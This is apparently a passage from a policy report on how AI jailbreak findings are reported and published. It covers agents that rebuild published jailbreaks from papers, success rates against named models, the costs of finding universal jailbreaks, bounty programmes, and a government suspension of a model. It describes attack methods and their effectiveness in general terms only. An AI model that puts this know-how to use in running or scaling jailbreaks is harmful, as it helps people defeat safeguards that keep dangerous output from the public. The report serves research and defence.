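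An embargo can't help the developer repair copies of a model that people have already downloaded. It can still protect hosted models that share the weakness, or give the developer time to improve the next version. If neither applies, the software argument for waiting is much weaker, and so is the argument that publication will speed up a patch.

An AI model's dangerous ability has no patch date from which to count a 30- or 90-day publication delay. The closest software precedent is CERT/CC's exception for flaws that could kill people, which allows secrecy until few vulnerable systems remain. With an AI model's abilities, the vulnerable systems may be other companies' software or something outside computing, and the developer who receives the report may be unable to fix them.

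## Attack papers turned into running code

A jailbreak paper describes an attack mostly in words, as an advisory describes a software flaw. To use the attack, someone has to turn the description into a program, and AI agents can now do this for many software flaws. Evidence on attacks against AI models is newer and more limited, but since 2025 researchers have been measuring how well agents reproduce machine-learning research in general.

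### Rebuilding ordinary research

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could reproduce the results of 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference. Each agent received a paper and some clarifications from its authors, but had to write all the code itself without looking at the original code. The researchers then ran the agent's code on a fresh machine, so it couldn't get credit by copying the paper's numbers into its output. A language model graded each attempt against a checklist that one of that paper's authors had helped to write. The checklists had 8,316 items in total, each covering whether the right code existed, whether it had run, or whether the results matched the paper. An agent's score is the share of items it satisfied, weighted by importance.

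The best agent in the main test, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts at each paper. OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6% on the same three. It led early on but hardly improved after the first hour. It could write a lot of code quickly but was poor at working out how to improve it.

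More recent scores look far higher, mainly because many come from Code-Dev, a cheaper version of the test that doesn't run the code and grades only whether it looks correct. Alibaba's Qwen team used Code-Dev in August 2026 to compare its own Qwen3.8-Max with other companies' models. In *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the full test, and their own system, AiScientist, did best.

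| Version of PaperBench | Year | Model or system | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% |
| Full | 2026 | GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex | 29.5% |
| Full | 2026 | AiScientist with the open-weight GLM-5 | 33.7% |
| Code only | 2025 | o1 | 43.4% |
| Code only | 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88.8% |
| Code only | 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.5% |
| Code only | 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | 93.0% |

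Comparing the 93.0% with the original 21.0% greatly overstates the progress. An o1 agent had already scored 43.4% on the code-only version in 2025, and the same agent scored only 24.4% on the full test. Even scores on the same version are only roughly comparable, because the researchers used different grading models and time limits. Starace and colleagues also warned that the original code for almost all the papers is online, so later models may have learned some of the answers in training.

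The models in the table's full-test rows are no longer the strongest, and newer ones can sometimes reproduce all of a paper's main results. The Decoder (2026), a technology news site, describes a run in which Qwen3.8-Max received a paper on training language models but no starter code. In about five days, it wrote 7,600 lines of code and reproduced all six of the paper's main results. It then tried 18 ideas of its own and improved on the paper's method. Alibaba chose this example to promote the model, so we can't infer from it how often such runs succeed.

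### Breaking published defences

Small changes to a picture, often too slight for a person to notice, can make an image classifier (a program that labels pictures) choose the wrong label. Researchers have published hundreds of papers on defences against this. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could break such defences, a task that human specialists write papers about.

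An agent receives the defence's code, 1,000 pictures and a limit on how much it may change each one. It can also receive the paper that introduced the defence. It must return altered pictures that the defended classifier mislabels. In the first version of the study, from March 2025, a defence counts as broken if the classifier's accuracy falls below half its accuracy on the original pictures. A program can score the attack by counting the wrong labels, without a human or AI judge.

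The benchmark contains 51 defences as researchers published them and 24 that specialists had rewritten as exercises for a self-study course. The strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises but only 37% of the real defences. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Opus 4 performed similarly on the exercises, breaking 75% and 79% of them, but Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and Sonnet 3.5 only 13%.

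The real defences were harder largely because research code is untidy. In the March version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got only 31 of the 51 defences into a form it could begin to attack, and it broke 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that the old version didn't have. Carlini and colleagues had similar trouble themselves, and could get the code to work for only 46 of the 211 suitable papers that had public code.

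The 37% figure dates from July 2025 and probably understates what the best models could do now, because they have improved so much since then. The study's findings about descriptions may be out of date for the same reason. In early experiments, giving an agent the paper about a defence didn't help and sometimes made it do worse. Agents usually got stuck on the code before they could use the paper. Even a published paper explaining how to break the defence made little difference.

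In the software experiments, by contrast, GPT-4 could exploit almost nothing without a description of the vulnerability. But breaking a defence is a different task from rebuilding an attack, because a paper about a defence doesn't explain how to defeat it. A jailbreak paper describes the attack, so its reader only has to get it running.

### Thirty jailbreaks rebuilt from papers

*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng et al., 2026) describes a system of AI agents that turns jailbreak papers into working programs. The system rebuilt 30 published attacks, 22 with help from the original code and 8 from the paper alone. Each took 28.2 minutes on average, with no human involved in the programming.

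To check the results, the researchers ran each rebuilt attack under conditions as close as possible to those in its paper and compared the attack success rates. This rate is the share of test requests on which a jailbreak succeeds, as scored by a stated judge. The rebuilt attacks' rates differed from the original rates by 5.7 percentage points on average, ranging from 16 points below to 20 points above.

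The paper's headline figure is an average difference of only +0.26 points, but this is less informative because differences in opposite directions cancel out, so one attack 10 points too high and another 10 points too low would average to zero. The system also retried attacks that had fallen more than 10 points short, but not those that had come out too high. Without these retries, the average would have been roughly two points lower.

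The next table groups the attacks by the material the agents had. The averages in the first two rows come from the individual results in the paper. The last two rows show a separate experiment in which the system rebuilt the same five attacks with and without the authors' code.

| Attacks | Agents worked from | Average success in the original papers | Average success when rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|
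| 22 | Paper and code | 81.8% | 83.8% |
| 8 | Paper alone | 90.0% | 85.6% |
| 5 | Paper alone | 77.0% | 66.5% |
| The same 5 | Paper and code | 77.0% | 86.3% |

The eight attacks without code came within about four points of their originals, so the text of these papers contained nearly everything the agents needed. Code made much more difference in the five-attack experiment, where it raised the average success rate by 19.8 points, but the gain was only about 5 points for two attacks and nearly 49 for another. Withholding code would therefore slow the use of some attacks far more than others.

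The researchers picked the five partly because they included the attacks whose rebuilt versions had most exceeded the original results. All of those had been rebuilt with code. This selection probably makes the code look more useful than it would for a typical attack, and helps explain how the rebuilt versions could outperform the originals by nine points. But authors may be more likely to release code for complicated attacks. If so, the eight attacks without code were easier than most to rebuild from text.

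According to Fang, Zheng and colleagues, the code mainly filled in small practical details the papers had left out, and rarely added a new idea. As with incomplete vulnerability reports, such gaps are more likely to delay a reader than to stop one, because an agent can try several settings and keep whichever works best.

For these 30 attacks, the system had removed most of the work of turning a description into a usable attack. There may always have been less of this work to do than with software vulnerabilities. An advisory for the calendar program would leave the attacker to turn a crash into control of the machine, which takes expertise. A jailbreak paper usually describes a finished attack, and most of the rebuilt programs were only a few hundred lines long. A competent programmer could probably have written many of them by hand, given more time. The system mainly saves that time and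 makes the attacks available to people who can't program.

### Which attacks, and against which models

The 30 attacks aren't a random sample. To make comparison easier, Fang, Zheng and colleagues considered only papers that had reported results on one of two common sets of harmful requests. They also left out attacks that use images or need access to a model's internal workings. The results may not hold for papers with unusual test conditions or attacks that need a lot of computing power. PaperBench's low scores on the full test suggest that papers with large experiments remain much harder to reproduce.

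Most of the target models were also old, with GPT-4 or GPT-4o used in 28 of the 30 comparisons with the original papers. Matching a paper's success rate on these models from 2023 and 2024 shows that the agents understood the paper, but the attack may no longer work on current models, whose developers have had time to train against it.

The researchers then ran all 30 attacks on ten models, using the same requests and the same judge. The average success rate was 78.8% against GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weakest of the ten, and 29.5% against GPT-5.1, the newest. It was 9.1% against GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on which half of the attacks never worked. Many attacks transferred poorly between models, including one that succeeded on every request to one model and on none to another.

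However, poor transfer offers less protection against an attacker who has the whole collection, because they can try each attack until one works. The most successful attack on GPT-5.1 worked on 94% of requests, and the most successful on GPT-OSS-120B worked on 82%. Rebuilding 30 attacks instead of one makes it much more likely that at least one will work against a particular model. At 28 minutes each, rebuilding 30 one after another would take about 14 hours.

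The success rate measures how often a judge, usually another language model, classifies an answer as a successful jailbreak under a given definition. It doesn't measure whether the answer is correct or tells an attacker anything new, so a high rate doesn't establish harm. Fang, Zheng and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge in three cases where the original researchers had used humans, so some of the difference from the original success rates may come from the scoring. They provide no evidence that anyone has used a rebuilt attack to hurt people.

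### Faster tests and easier misuse

The researchers built the system because tests of AI safeguards go out of date. Jailbreaks appear faster than people can add them to benchmarks, and by the researchers' account, it is usually weeks or months before someone programs a new attack. Until then, a model can score well because the test doesn't include the attacks that would defeat it. Papers also use different requests, settings and judges, so it's hard to compare the strength of their attacks. In a plain-language summary of *Jailbreak Foundry*, the researchers argue that safety testing shouldn't depend on "scattered, hard-to-repeat experiments".

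The results on GPT-OSS-120B support this argument. A developer who tested that model only with the 15 attacks it fully resisted would have thought it very safe and missed the one that worked on 82% of requests. If an agent can add a new attack to the test within an hour of its publication, developers can find such weaknesses sooner. But repairing them can take months when the attack is a general procedure, while an attacker can use a rebuilt attack at once. How much defenders benefit therefore depends on how quickly they act on the results.

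Fang, Zheng and colleagues describe the system as dual use and warn that it "may lower the barrier for misuse" by making known attacks easier to reproduce and run on a large scale. They call for responsible release practices and have made the system's code public.

Withholding any single paper may matter less in future. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents have devised new attacks that outperform more than 30 published methods, although the agents did much worse without those methods to build on.

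## How AI attack findings are reported and published now

Someone who finds a jailbreak can report it to the model's developer, apply to a paid programme, send it to a public coordinating body, write a paper or post it online. The main developers exclude jailbreaks from their general programmes for reporting flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic also run programmes that accept certain kinds of jailbreak, but the paid ones require secrecy, which at Anthropic can continue after the flaw is fixed. Researchers who publish papers largely decide for themselves whom to warn and what to leave out.

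### Finding somewhere to send it

The finder of the calendar flaw had one group of maintainers to contact, but researchers who described attacks on commercial models in a September 2026 paper had to contact three companies, each in a different way. They wrote to Anthropic's user-safety address in April and again in May. They also emailed safety researchers whose addresses appeared on Anthropic's papers, and those researchers promised to pass the report on. For OpenAI, they filled in a form meant for reporting content. For Google, they used the reporting tool inside the Gemini chatbot twice on the same day.

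*FLARE-AI* (Longpre et al.) compares 12 reporting systems run by developers, security bodies and AI incident databases. Nine allow public disclosure, eight coordinate with other organisations, and only three accept anonymous reports. Their forms range from 7 to 53 fields. Longer forms help recipients judge how urgent a report is, but discourage people from reporting.

Longpre and colleagues found that many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Even fewer knew about bodies such as CERT/CC, which takes reports about any company's system and lets the finder stay anonymous. Developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of problem. Longpre and colleagues think this confusion is one reason so many jailbreaks appear on social media. People who receive reports also told them it is critical to know whether the finder has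 already published or is about to, but only the CERT/CC and Google forms include this question.

Government institutes mostly test safeguards by arrangement with the developer. Before Fable 5 launched, Anthropic worked with the US government, Britain's AISI and several private organisations, and together they spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

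### What the developers' programmes allow

Many software companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Anthropic's bounty policy, dated May 2026, covers the company's infrastructure and code. It excludes jailbreaks and gives a separate email address for reporting them.

OpenAI (2026) added a Safety Bug Bounty in March for problems that don't count as ordinary security vulnerabilities. It accepts prompt injection attacks that hijack a user's AI agent if they work at least half the time. It also covers leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways to get around account bans. Jailbreaks are again out of scope, although OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a clear remedy.

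Both companies accept jailbreak reports through narrower programmes. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned a temporary bounty for biological risks into a permanent private one and doubled the top reward to $50,000. To win it, an accepted applicant must find a universal jailbreak that defeats a fixed set of safety questions. The earlier version, described in *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, required a single prompt that got answers to all five questions from a fresh chat without triggering the moderation system.

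Anthropic has offered a bounty for universal jailbreaks of classifiers it had not yet deployed. An attack found then doesn't yet endanger anyone, unless it also works on models already in use. Since July 2026 Anthropic has also run an unpaid programme for jailbreaks that get cyberattack help from Fable 5. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit to it without signing a confidentiality agreement. They are also the source for the publication terms of both Anthropic jailbreak programmes in the table.

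| Programme | Jailbreaks accepted | When the finder may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's security bug bounty | None; separate email address | After written confirmation from Anthropic |
| Anthropic's weapons-related bounty | Universal jailbreaks | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme | Jailbreaks of Fable 5 for cyberattacks | After agreeing the timing with Anthropic |
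| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | None as a rule | The announcement gives no terms |
| OpenAI's Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks for biological risks | The finder must sign a confidentiality agreement |

OpenAI's agreement for the GPT-5.5 programme covered every prompt, answer, finding and communication. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have.

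The rewards also differ. OpenAI's bug bounty now pays up to $172,000, including bonuses, for an exceptional critical finding (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). That is more than three times the top reward for a universal biological jailbreak, although a maximum that includes bonuses is a poor guide to what a typical finder receives.

Anthropic's security policy contains the clearest legal promise. The company promises not to sue over good-faith research that follows its rules, a commitment known as a safe harbour, but it alone decides whether someone acted in good faith. It will acknowledge a report within three business days and won't try to stop researchers from reporting similar flaws to other companies. The policy also supports the right to publish, but the finder may not reveal even that a flaw exists until Anthropic confirms in writing,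 and the policy sets no deadline for that confirmation.

These promises may do little to protect someone who emails Anthropic a jailbreak, because they concern "vulnerabilities" and the same policy puts jailbreaks outside the programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that trying to get harmful answers from a model usually breaks its developer's terms of use, so someone reporting a jailbreak may have to admit to a violation.

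### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic opened its cyber jailbreak programme after the US government reacted to a jailbreak of Fable 5. The company had released Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from both models. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

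The government restored access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department did so after reviewing the national security concerns.

Anthropic said on 12 June that the government's letter of that day gave no details of those concerns. It understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak. Anthropic had seen a demonstration of the technique, which uncovered a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It later traced the order to the Amazon researchers' report, but didn't say how the report had reached the government or whether Amazon had told Anthropic first.

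The order was therefore more than a reaction to online rumours, though such rumours were also circulating. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) reported that people had bypassed the model's restrictions soon after launch. Anthropic considered every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June to be minor. Most of the technical detail about the incident comes from Anthropic itself.

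Anthropic concluded that companies and governments lacked an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. It promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and to let officials test the new safeguards it builds in response. It also said it would monitor its main reporting channels around the clock.

The draft severity scale that Anthropic published in July adds up four scores:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
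- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack
- how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The last score depends partly on whether the finder publishes the technique. A technique that is already public gets the maximum, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. Publishing a jailbreak can therefore raise its severity on Anthropic's scale, which Anthropic intends to use to decide how quickly to respond. A finder who feels ignored may get more attention by posting the technique. This doesn't work for jailbreaks that give attackers nothing new, because Anthropic stops scoring when the first score is zero and treats the finding as informational.

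### Three proposals from 2025

A year before the Fable 5 order, Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argued in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* that reporting of AI flaws lagged far behind reporting of software security flaws. The paper has 34 authors from machine learning, software security, law, social science and policy. Longpre and Appel explain in their summary that many researchers who find a flaw never report it, and others tell only one of the affected developers. Terms of service can also discourage people from looking for flaws, for example by banning "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection.

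Their first proposal was a standard flaw report and rules of conduct for researchers. The report would identify the system, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name the policy it violates. A second developer could then read the same report without asking the finder to write a new one.

The second was for developers to run broad disclosure programmes that cover safety problems as well as security flaws and offer a legal safe harbour. People could report anonymously and still answer questions while the developer worked on a fix. Longpre and Appel want a stronger safe harbour than Anthropic's. Under theirs, a company would refrain from legal action unless it had evidence that the researcher broke its published rules. Anthropic keeps the "sole" right to decide who qualifies, so a researcher can't be sure of protection in advance.

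Their third proposal was a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass each report to everyone affected. That could include the model's developer, companies that host it, makers of apps built on it and government agencies. For sensitive flaws, the centre would set a delay before the public was told, and it would handle developers' requests for more time.

FLARE-AI, the tool that Longpre and others released in 2026, puts much of the first proposal and part of the third into practice. Its form has up to 30 fields, but a finder has to fill in only six. The tool turns the answers into a machine-readable report and suggests recipients, but the finder chooses who receives it. The tool doesn't keep a copy. While designing it, the researchers consulted 49 people from 32 organisations, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Several organisations have committed to receiving its reports.

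The tool removes the need to fill in the same form many times, but it can't make a company reply, and it doesn't set deadlines, settle disputes about severity or offer legal protection. Security researchers tried early versions on real flaws they had found, which helped the designers remove confusing questions. The designers haven't yet measured whether people now report more flaws or companies fix them sooner.

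### Barton-Cooper and Gleave's complaints

In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who have both found universal jailbreaks, argued that jailbreak disclosure was still broken. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, an AI safety research organisation, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments.

They complain that many companies have no official route for reporting jailbreaks, and they tried some of the alternatives. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI's address for safety problems. The report included screenshots of the model explaining how to build a chemical weapon, with the dangerous details partly removed. He received only an automatic reply. At Google, the two could mark an answer as unsafe or fill in a form about illegal content. Neither option let them explain the method behind the answer or came with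 any assurance that Google would act.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's second complaint is about confidentiality agreements. Suppose a student joins OpenAI's Bio Bounty and finds a prompt that also works on Claude and Gemini. The agreement protects the public from an early leak, but they think its wording leaves unclear whether the student may warn Anthropic and Google, who could then block the prompt. In traditional software disclosure, a finder stayed silent publicly for a few months but could still tell other affected companies privately.

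They also object that developers themselves grade the reports, often by unpublished criteria. Companies like to advertise how well their models withstand testing, so they have a reason to call a jailbreak minor. Even Gleave's organisation, which has contacts at most of the large developers, finds that developers listen but dispute the severity and set their own timetable for repairs.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits makes this worse, because a company that keeps a careful record of a dangerous flaw may later have to produce it in court. The motive is plausible, but they give no example of a company ignoring a report for this reason. Reports would also go unanswered if a company's safety team were small or disorganised.

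They slightly overstate it when they write that people outside the bounties have nowhere safe to send a weapons-related jailbreak, since Anthropic's May policy invites anyone to email jailbreaks of all kinds. But an email address with no promise of a reply is a weak substitute for a programme, as Barton-Cooper found with xAI.

For the short term, they ask developers to make four changes:

- Limit confidentiality agreements to full prompts and harmful answers. Finders could describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period, and could always tell governments and other affected developers.
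- Publish the criteria for a severe jailbreak, ideally with an appeal to an independent expert.
- Accept reports all year round and for many kinds of harm, instead of during short campaigns on one subject.
- Share data on jailbreaks and defences with each other regularly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already have an agreement for this through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, but outsiders can't see how much they use it.

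Later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC. It would notify every affected developer and the relevant governments at once under a limited embargo, then help the finder publish. Longpre and colleagues proposed a centre with similar functions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse would also grade each jailbreak, pay the finder from a fund supported by the developers, and publish statistics on how long repairs take.

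Google has responded that disclosure programmes don't suit jailbreaks. Anthropic's programme for Fable 5 meets several of the demands, including the freedom to warn other companies, but only for cyberattacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute its openness to government pressure, and the timing supports them, because Anthropic announced the programme on the day the export controls ended. The subject may also matter, since a company could reasonably be more nervous about publishing a method that yields instructions for a biological weapon.

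Secrecy also hurts the developer if it drives finders away. Some people who refuse to sign an agreement post their jailbreaks on X instead. Anthropic has written that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious finder might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

### What researchers leave out of their papers

Researchers who publish outside these programmes have made very different choices. The cases below aren't a representative sample, so they can't show which choice is most common.

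*Whisper Leak* (2025), which describes a privacy attack on AI services rather than a jailbreak, comes closest to ordinary software disclosure. The researchers told 28 providers about the problem in June 2025 and waited until November to publish. OpenAI and xAI had defences in place by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October. Other providers refused to make changes, and several never answered repeated messages. If the researchers had waited for every provider, they might never have published.

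*Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) came out during the embargo on its findings. It describes flaws in systems that AI agents use to make purchases. The researchers notified three organisations on 6 July 2026 and published the paper the same month, without attack code or the exact location of the flaws. They planned to release both on 4 October, 90 days after the notice. When the paper appeared, two organisations had yet to reply, and Google's reward programme for open-source software had declined the reports.

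This arrangement gives readers an early warning, but it relies on the missing details being hard to work out. Madhavapeddy's agent found a flaw given little more than its type and the code to search. A paper that explains how a flaw works could give an attacker more information than that, even with the code removed.

*ADVERSA* (2026) tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without notifying the companies. The stated reason was that the jailbreaks relied on general approaches other researchers had already described, so there was no new technical flaw to report. The paper withheld the exact prompts because they might help attackers, but offered them to researchers on request. These two decisions are somewhat inconsistent, because developers could probably use the exact prompts too, for instance to train a classifier.

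MLCommons, an industry group that produces AI benchmarks, withheld even more. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models and found that jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%. They didn't publish the prompts, the code or the list of specific attacks. MLCommons consulted companies and others before deciding what to release, and it lets approved auditors and trusted researchers examine the evidence under controlled conditions.

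All the attacks came from earlier papers, practitioners' reports or community submissions, so Maple and colleagues were withholding a tested selection with working code rather than a new technique. They also withheld it because developers could train their models to resist the listed attacks, which would raise the models' scores without making them safer in general. The drawback is that outsiders can't repeat the test without permission. The Jailbreak Foundry team, by contrast, released its code.

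*Unvalidated Trust* (2025) makes its test procedure, scoring rules and cleaned-up prompts public. Only the affected companies and peer reviewers can get the full transcripts, which they can check but must keep private. They can also receive a cryptographic commitment, a kind of digital fingerprint that shows whether anyone has since altered the files.

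## The argument for publishing AI attack findings differently

Researchers who leave out prompts, delay a paper or show transcripts only to reviewers believe that ordinary publication would help attackers too much. The case for that belief has five premises:

1. A description of an attack now lets people without its discoverers' skill run it.
2. The people who would misuse it don't already have something as good.
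3. Publishing later, or with less detail, would hold them up.
4. Developers would use the time to fix the flaw.
5. The loss to replication, defence and public pressure is smaller than the gain.

If all five premises hold for a finding, its discoverers should publish it later, in less detail or to fewer people than an ordinary result. Someone who is 80% sure of each premise, and thinks they are independent, should be only about 33% sure that all five hold (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The figure is only an illustration, because the premises aren't independent and most can be partly true. But a researcher can find each premise plausible and still have a weak case overall. Which premises hold, and how far, also varies from one jailbreak to the next.

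### Running an attack from its description

AI agents rebuilt 30 published jailbreaks in about 28 minutes each, eight of them from the paper alone, so a reader no longer has to do the programming.

According to *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, the people who gain most from a publication are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use a finding but not to discover it themselves. Coding agents extend this zone to people with less skill. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram already trains members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and attack plans.

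The best counterexample is *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), which presents a new class of attacks on the safeguards of leading models. The researchers watched experienced engineers try to build the attack from the public paper, and concluded that doing so took substantial further research. But the paper deliberately omitted important details, which most jailbreak papers include. The test shows that careful editing can keep readers from reproducing an attack, at least for a while. Coding agents might get a different result, since they can try many variants with little effort.

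Someone who can run a jailbreak may still be unable to use the answer. Anthropic's draft severity scale has one score for how much skill with language models the attack requires, and another for whether the model's output would help an expert in cyberattacks or only a beginner. If only some of the answers work and it takes an expert to pick them out, the second score falls. An agent that rebuilds a jailbreak for a beginner doesn't give that person the expertise to recognise a wrong answer. The premise is therefore well supported for running attacks, but less so for causing harm with them.

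### What attackers already have

In July 2026, Gleave's organisation FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak instead of using someone else's. It defined a universal jailbreak as one that succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as cyberattacks. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), its researchers built software that combined the components of known jailbreaks in many ways, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models. They then calculated the cost for an attacker who already had the same software.

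A universal jailbreak, meaning one that works in every field, cost $58 to develop for Grok 4.5, and a jailbreak for cyberattacks alone cost $24. An attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker would have to spend more than $14,000 to find one this way. Publishing a universal jailbreak would therefore save other attackers $58 for Grok 4.5 and, by that estimate, more than $14,000 for Fable 5 or Sol. The larger sum is a lot of money for one angry person but very little for a government.

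The prices depend on the software. FAR.AI notes that for some models, an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, so that model can be jailbroken, though with difficulty.

People who favour open publication reply that an attacker can use a weaker model or an older jailbreak. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which describes the public jailbreak collection JailbreakBench, notes that the code for most attacks is already public. *Blind Compliance* (2026) compares a well-known jailbreak with the language of coercive control, a form of abuse. It reproduces the jailbreak's text, partly because such texts already circulate freely among hobbyists while few other researchers have studied them.

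The Fable 5 affair raised the same question. CyberScoop reported that US officials apparently reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. But Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that security expert Alex Stamos, who had spoken to technical staff on several sides, said what Amazon found did not appear to be unique to Anthropic's models. Anthropic's tests later supported his view.

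If the officials were right about foreign adversaries, keeping the jailbreak secret would do little to stop them, though it might still stop other people. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers should consider everyone who might misuse a finding, not only the most capable. They also reject the excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing, because every group could say so, and then nobody would hold anything back. They suggest researchers ask what they would want the whole field to do.

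That is a good reply when the finding would give ordinary attackers something new, such as a universal jailbreak of a very capable and well-protected model, but it doesn't support the premise for the many jailbreaks that are no better than those already online.

### Whether delay or omission holds attackers up

The claim that leaving out the code slows attackers conflicts with the claim that a description is enough to run the attack. If an agent can rebuild a jailbreak from a paper, withholding the code won't delay anyone for long. To slow attackers, researchers would also have to delay the description or remove enough detail that an agent can't work from it.

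The *Boundary Point* researchers cut theirs and published neither code nor attack prompts. They expected this to delay the strongest attackers only a little, because they thought the main idea was natural enough that sophisticated groups were probably exploring something similar.

Delay has a similar weakness, because others may make the same discovery in the meantime. In 2019, OpenAI held back the largest version of its language model GPT-2, fearing that people would use it to produce fake news in bulk. Shevlane and Dafoe report that two master's students at Brown University then made and published their own version to show that withholding a model was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, criticised OpenAI for waiting several months when the delay for software flaws was often about one month.

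However, the students were copying a model that OpenAI had already described, whereas an attacker who has never heard of a jailbreak has nothing to copy. In the cohttp case that Schneier publicised, an AI agent found a software flaw from a vague hint, but that hint included a type of flaw and a place to look. An announcement that someone has jailbroken a leading model gives attackers much less information, because researchers have jailbroken all of the leading models. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that UK AISI succeeded against every system it tested.

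A delay also needs to last only until the developer has a fix, so its usefulness depends on what the developer does.

### Whether developers use the time

Some developers have responded well to attack findings. Within three weeks, Anthropic blocked almost all uses of the technique in Amazon's report. The *Boundary Point* researchers gave the companies they tested at least six weeks' notice, and both companies reproduced the attack with UK AISI and began work on defences. Davies found that jailbreaking some models took 10 minutes at first and 7 hours six months later, and attributed such gains to engineering work rather than to the models becoming more intelligent.

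One objection is that some findings have no good fix. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and created Microsoft's first bug bounty, read Amazon's report while Fable 5 was suspended. She wrote in her firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed", because programmers make the same requests when they repair their own code. She was too pessimistic about the fix, since Anthropic's new classifier did block the technique. But the classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests, which is the kind of damage to defenders she predicted.

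A more troubling objection is that developers may do nothing. Futurism reports that the researchers Michael Fire and Lior Rokach warned the makers of several leading models about a universal jailbreak. Some didn't reply, and others said their bug bounties didn't cover it. FAR.AI's results suggest that lack of time wasn't the main problem for the weakest models. Every weakness it found belonged to a known class of attack that other developers were already defending against, so delaying publication by another 90 days would probably have made little difference.

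In software, people who find a flaw usually give the developer a deadline, after which they publish. The threat of publication may work less well for jailbreaks, because the victims are often not the developer's customers, and a developer who ignores the report might lose little except reputation. Still, unlike an open-ended promise of secrecy, a deadline limits how long the finder's silence can protect a developer who does nothing.

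### What secrecy costs everyone else

When an attack is withheld, other researchers can't run it to check the findings. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), a study of how well AI agents exploit and repair software, withholds the exploits, the patches and the full records of what the agents did. It provides anonymised results that others can reanalyse, but acknowledges that outsiders can't easily rerun the experiment. Leaving the jailbreak out of *Blind Compliance* would have made the work impossible, because the paper was about the jailbreak's wording.

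Withholding attack findings hurts defenders most when people outside the large AI companies have to act on them. *GitInject* (2026) describes prompt injection attacks on AI agents that help to build and test software. The countermeasures take little effort, but each project's maintainers have to apply them, and they can't do that if nobody tells them. With a jailbreak of a hosted chatbot, only the developer can change the safeguards.

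The Fable 5 affair shows how withholding findings can harm public debate. The US government acted on a report that almost nobody outside the companies involved had seen. Moussouris said she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. Security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift its controls, and her colleagues signed without having read the report. Axios described a wider worry that the government was creating unwritten rules for AI security research. If Amazon's researchers had published a summary of what the model produced, outsiders could have judged much sooner whether it was dangerous.

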